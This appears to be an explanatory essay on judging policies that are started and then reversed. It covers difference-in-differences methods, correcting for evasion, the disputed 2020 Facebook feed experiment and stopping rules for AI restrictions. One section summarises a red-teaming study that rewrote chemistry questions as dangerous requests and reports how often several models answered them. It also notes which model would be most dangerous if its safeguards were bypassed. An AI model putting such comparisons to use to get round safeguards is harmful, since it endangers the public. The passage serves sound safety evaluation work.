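Governments rarely switch policies at random, but they adopt and drop them at different times, which allows difference-in-differences comparisons. Most versions of that method assume a policy stays in place once it begins. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) found that this assumption is often wrong. Among the 100 most-cited papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2015 to 2019, 26 used a standard regression of this type, but only four studied a simple on-or-off policy that stayed on.

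Their estimator measures how much outcomes in a place have changed since the last period before it first changed its policy, and compares that with the change over the same time in places that began with the same policy and haven't altered it yet. In this invented example, one country restricts an AI model for two quarters and then lifts the restriction.

| Quarter | Restriction | Incidents in that country | Average in countries that never restricted | Estimated effect |
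|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 12 | 10 | |
| 2 | On | 9 | 10 | −3 |
| 3 | On | 7 | 9 | −4 |
| 4 | Lifted | 11 | 11 | −2 |

In the third quarter, for example, incidents are down by five in the country and by one elsewhere, so the estimated effect is four fewer incidents. The fourth-quarter estimate is carryover, the effect that remains after the six-month restriction ended. The estimates in the last column add up to nine incidents prevented over the whole episode, compared with never restricting the model.

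*Difference-in-Differences for Heterogeneous Effects of General Treatment Strategies Accounting for Time-Varying Covariates* (2026) points out that when places switch a policy on and off, existing methods estimate the effect of starting it compared with never starting. That estimate doesn't show what would have happened if a country had kept a restriction it dropped. The paper sets out a way to estimate the effect of starting and continuing, which someone needs to know to argue that a government should have persisted.

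De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method assumes that nobody acts on a policy before it changes. Chinese companies broke that assumption when they stockpiled chips before new US limits. The method also assumes that places with the same starting policy would have followed parallel trends if none had changed it. The starting policy matters because its effects can continue after it changes. A country that has just lifted a restriction is a poor comparison for one that never had it, since the first country's incident rate may still be returning to normal.

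Such mistakes can reverse a result. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined a study of American states that loosened their banking rules in the 1990s. The study found that the effect on lending appeared quickly and then vanished, but their estimates suggest that the effects on the growth of lending and house prices lasted. They also show that the original method can give a long-run estimate with the wrong sign, even if the policy has the same effect everywhere.

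The method can't be used when every place changes policy at once, because none is left to compare with. Japan has only one central bank, for example, so Hayashi and Koeda had to model the Bank's decisions instead. A government that plans to lift a restriction could avoid the problem by lifting it region by region. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) adapts the method to policies that start more than once by treating each start as a separate episode and comparing places with the same recent history.

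### Correcting for evasion

Suppose incidents fall by 4% in a group that a restriction covers, but 60% of the group evaded it. If the evaders carried on exactly as before, the whole fall came from the other 40%, and the effect on them was

4% / 0.4 = 10%

This correction can explain why a restriction that strongly affects those it reaches shows a weak overall result, but the correction is easy to misuse. In the table, the overall fall stays at 4% and one assumption changes at a time.

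| Assumption | Implied fall among those actually restricted |
|---|---|
| Evaders unaffected | 10% |
| Incidents among evaders also fell by 2%, since evasion takes effort | 7% |
| Incidents among evaders rose by 3%, since they moved to a less safe model | 14.5% |
| Evaders unaffected, but they had caused 90% of incidents | 40% |
| Evaders unaffected, but only 50% evaded | 8% |
| Evaders unaffected, but 80% evaded | 20% |

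The fourth row is the most worrying for AI restrictions. The formula needs the share of incidents that evaders caused, not their share of users, and people who intend harm have the most reason to get around a ban. If nobody knows evaders' share of incidents, the corrected figure could be almost anything.

Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the error, so a fall of 4%, give or take 3 points, becomes a fall of 10%, give or take 7.5. Even an accurate figure describes only the people who complied, and the evaders may respond quite differently if the government forces them to comply too. The uncorrected 4% is the estimate of what the restriction achieved in practice.

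### The Facebook election experiment

Facebook temporarily changed its feed around the US presidential election of November 2020, while researchers were running an experiment on it. The experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes.

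Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the algorithmic feed had changed during the experiment. Facebook had made 63 emergency ("break-glass") changes to push untrustworthy election news down the feed, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Using separate data from Facebook's owner, Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% during the period from 3 November to March. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for much of the 40.9% gap, which readers could wrongly credit to Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

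Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and agreed that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and noted that they had warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

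Random assignment made the experiment a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn, but it could not show how the ordinary algorithm would have performed. For a rough estimate of the difference, we can set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, which makes the share in the algorithmic feed 59.1. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78, without them. The ordinary algorithm would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%, not 41%. If the changes mattered only from 3 November, they affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and the reduction would have been about 32%.

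On these figures, Facebook's ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but its advantage may have been little more than half as large as reported. The calculation assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed. If the changes also discouraged people from sharing misinformation, both feeds improved and the correction should be smaller. But Bagchi and colleagues note that misinformation may have surged after the election, in which case the 24% figure understates the changes' effect. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

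The X experiment raises a separate doubt about the finding on attitudes. If an algorithm has already shaped which accounts people follow, moving them to a chronological feed for three months may not undo its effect.

Facebook relaxed the emergency measures and then tightened them again, which was close to a withdrawal design. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) divided the period into four phases. Guess and several Meta employees were co-authors. The table covers posts that people re-shared at least 100 times.

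| Phase | Emergency measures | Average re-shares, misinformation | Average re-shares, all posts | Misinformation relative to all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to early October 2020 | Few | 770 | 951 | 81% |
| October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 928 | 53% |
| Rest of December | Few | 572 | 885 | 65% |
| January 2021 | Many | 534 | 798 | 67% |

Average re-sharing of misinformation moved in the predicted direction at all three switches. But re-sharing of all posts was falling throughout, and re-sharing of misinformation did not fall relative to that trend at the last switch. That policy reversal was also endogenous, because Facebook took some of its January measures in response to the storming of the US Capitol, which probably also increased the supply of misinformation.

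The number of widely shared misinformation posts is better evidence. It rose about tenfold in early and mid-December, as Facebook withdrew its measures, and González-Bailón and colleagues point out that misinformation doesn't normally surge at that time of year. The drop before the election is harder to interpret because it began in July, well before the October measures. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Facebook had "pulled many switches" and that no one could say which mattered.

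Missing records make these problems worse. González-Bailón and colleagues asked Meta for details of the measures but did not get them, so they relied on leaks and news reports. They date a withdrawal to December 2020, while Bagchi and colleagues treat November to March as a single period of possible changes. The two teams therefore use different accounts of when the measures were on.

### Testing a safeguard without waiting for harm

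An AI developer can safely compare a model with and without a safeguard in a laboratory. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (July 2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found that most companies reported only one of the two results, and argued that companies should always publish both.

Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 7% of dangerous requests with a safeguard on. If the model answers 70% with the safeguard off, the safeguard stops nine-tenths of the dangerous answers. If it answers only 8% with the safeguard off, the model is probably incapable or naturally cautious, and the safeguard does almost nothing. The difference will matter when the company puts the same safeguard on a stronger model.

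Bowen and colleagues illustrated the idea with four then-current models. They tested each model's knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry with questions harmless enough not to trigger its safeguards, then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
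| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 knew the most chemistry of the three models that look equally safe in the last column, so it would have been the most dangerous of them if someone had got past its safeguards. FAR.AI had no access to the unprotected models and used the harmless questions as a substitute, so these figures are not a true comparison with and without safeguards. Only the developer, or a government institute with special access, can run that comparison.

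Such a test measures an intermediate outcome. It shows whether a safeguard blocks the requests that testers thought of, but real attackers may find others or switch to another company's model. It also has to include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score. Still, it takes days instead of years, and the company can repeat it whenever it changes the safeguard.

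### Asking a language model

People now ask chatbots whether a policy worked, which requires reasoning about what would have happened without it. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on 40 real policies whose effects researchers had already measured. The models answered 79.6% of all questions correctly. They got nearly all the yes-or-no questions right, but 69.3% of the questions about whether an outcome had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

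When the question included a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had had no effect, the models' accuracy on the three-way questions fell from 72% to 34%, about the same as guessing. This matters for measures that people already call failures, because users may include that verdict in their question without noticing. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 93%, but asking the same question ten times and taking the most common answer hardly helped, since the models tended to repeat their mistakes.

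One of the four models, GPT-5.2, was right 96% of the time overall, and newer models may do better. But the study used well-known policies with published results. A measure that a government dropped after three weeks usually has no such results, so a model has much less evidence to use.

### What to settle before a measure starts

Most of the problems in judging a reversed measure are easier to prevent than to repair. Before a measure starts, its authors should write down:

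- how large an effect they expect, at what coverage, and after what lag
- which intermediate outcomes should change first, and by how much
- which group, region or product will serve as a comparison
- the earliest date on which anyone could fairly judge the final outcome
- who will keep the records, including the dates and content of every change, if the measure ends early

The earliest date can be calculated from the expected effect and the number of events. The restriction in the first example halves incidents wherever it applies. For that restriction, the table shows how long after any lag the evidence typically takes to reach ten to one for or against it.

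| What evaluators count | Normal number a month | Restriction covers all use | Restriction covers 40% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 0.5 | 24 to 30 months | 17 to 18 years |
| Early warning signs, such as successful attempts to get dangerous instructions | 50 | 7 to 9 days | About 2 months |

A disputed restriction is unlikely to stay in place for the 17 years it would take to find out whether it works. If coverage is likely to be so low that a test would take that long, the people who write the restriction should say at the start that they will judge it by the early signs, and explain why they expect those signs to predict serious incidents.

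Critics may object that a minimum waiting period protects bad measures. A restriction can do harm from the first day, such as by stopping security teams from repairing their software, and telling the people harmed to wait two years for better data does little to help them. A measure's harms also often appear sooner than its benefits, as they do when a central bank fights inflation.

A better answer is to agree in advance on the conditions for stopping early. For a safety filter, the rules might be:

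- Loosen the filter if it blocks more than 2% of harmless requests for four weeks in a row.
- Redesign it if more than half of the people it should stop still get through after three months.
- Withdraw it if the evidence from serious incidents reaches ten to one against it.

The earliest date for a verdict then applies to claims about the final benefit, and doesn't stop anyone from acting on the costs.

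The third rule needs care because people will check the numbers repeatedly. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that a working measure failed, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of at least one such error. A likelihood ratio accumulated over the whole trial keeps this risk from growing with each check. If the filter has the predicted effect and the normal incident rate is correct, the chance that the ratio ever reaches ten to one against the filter is at most 10%, however often people look.

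Stopping rules also affect what researchers can learn from a withdrawal. Withdrawing a filter after a bad run of incidents is an endogenous reversal, meaning that the outcome being studied triggered it. A withdrawal is usually easier to interpret if it was triggered by the filter blocking too many harmless requests, because the number of those requests has little to do with how many attacks happen that month.

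Some harms, such as AI companies gradually becoming less open with regulators, develop too slowly for these rules to catch. An expiry date would at least force the government to decide whether to continue, but companies that know the date may wait for it.
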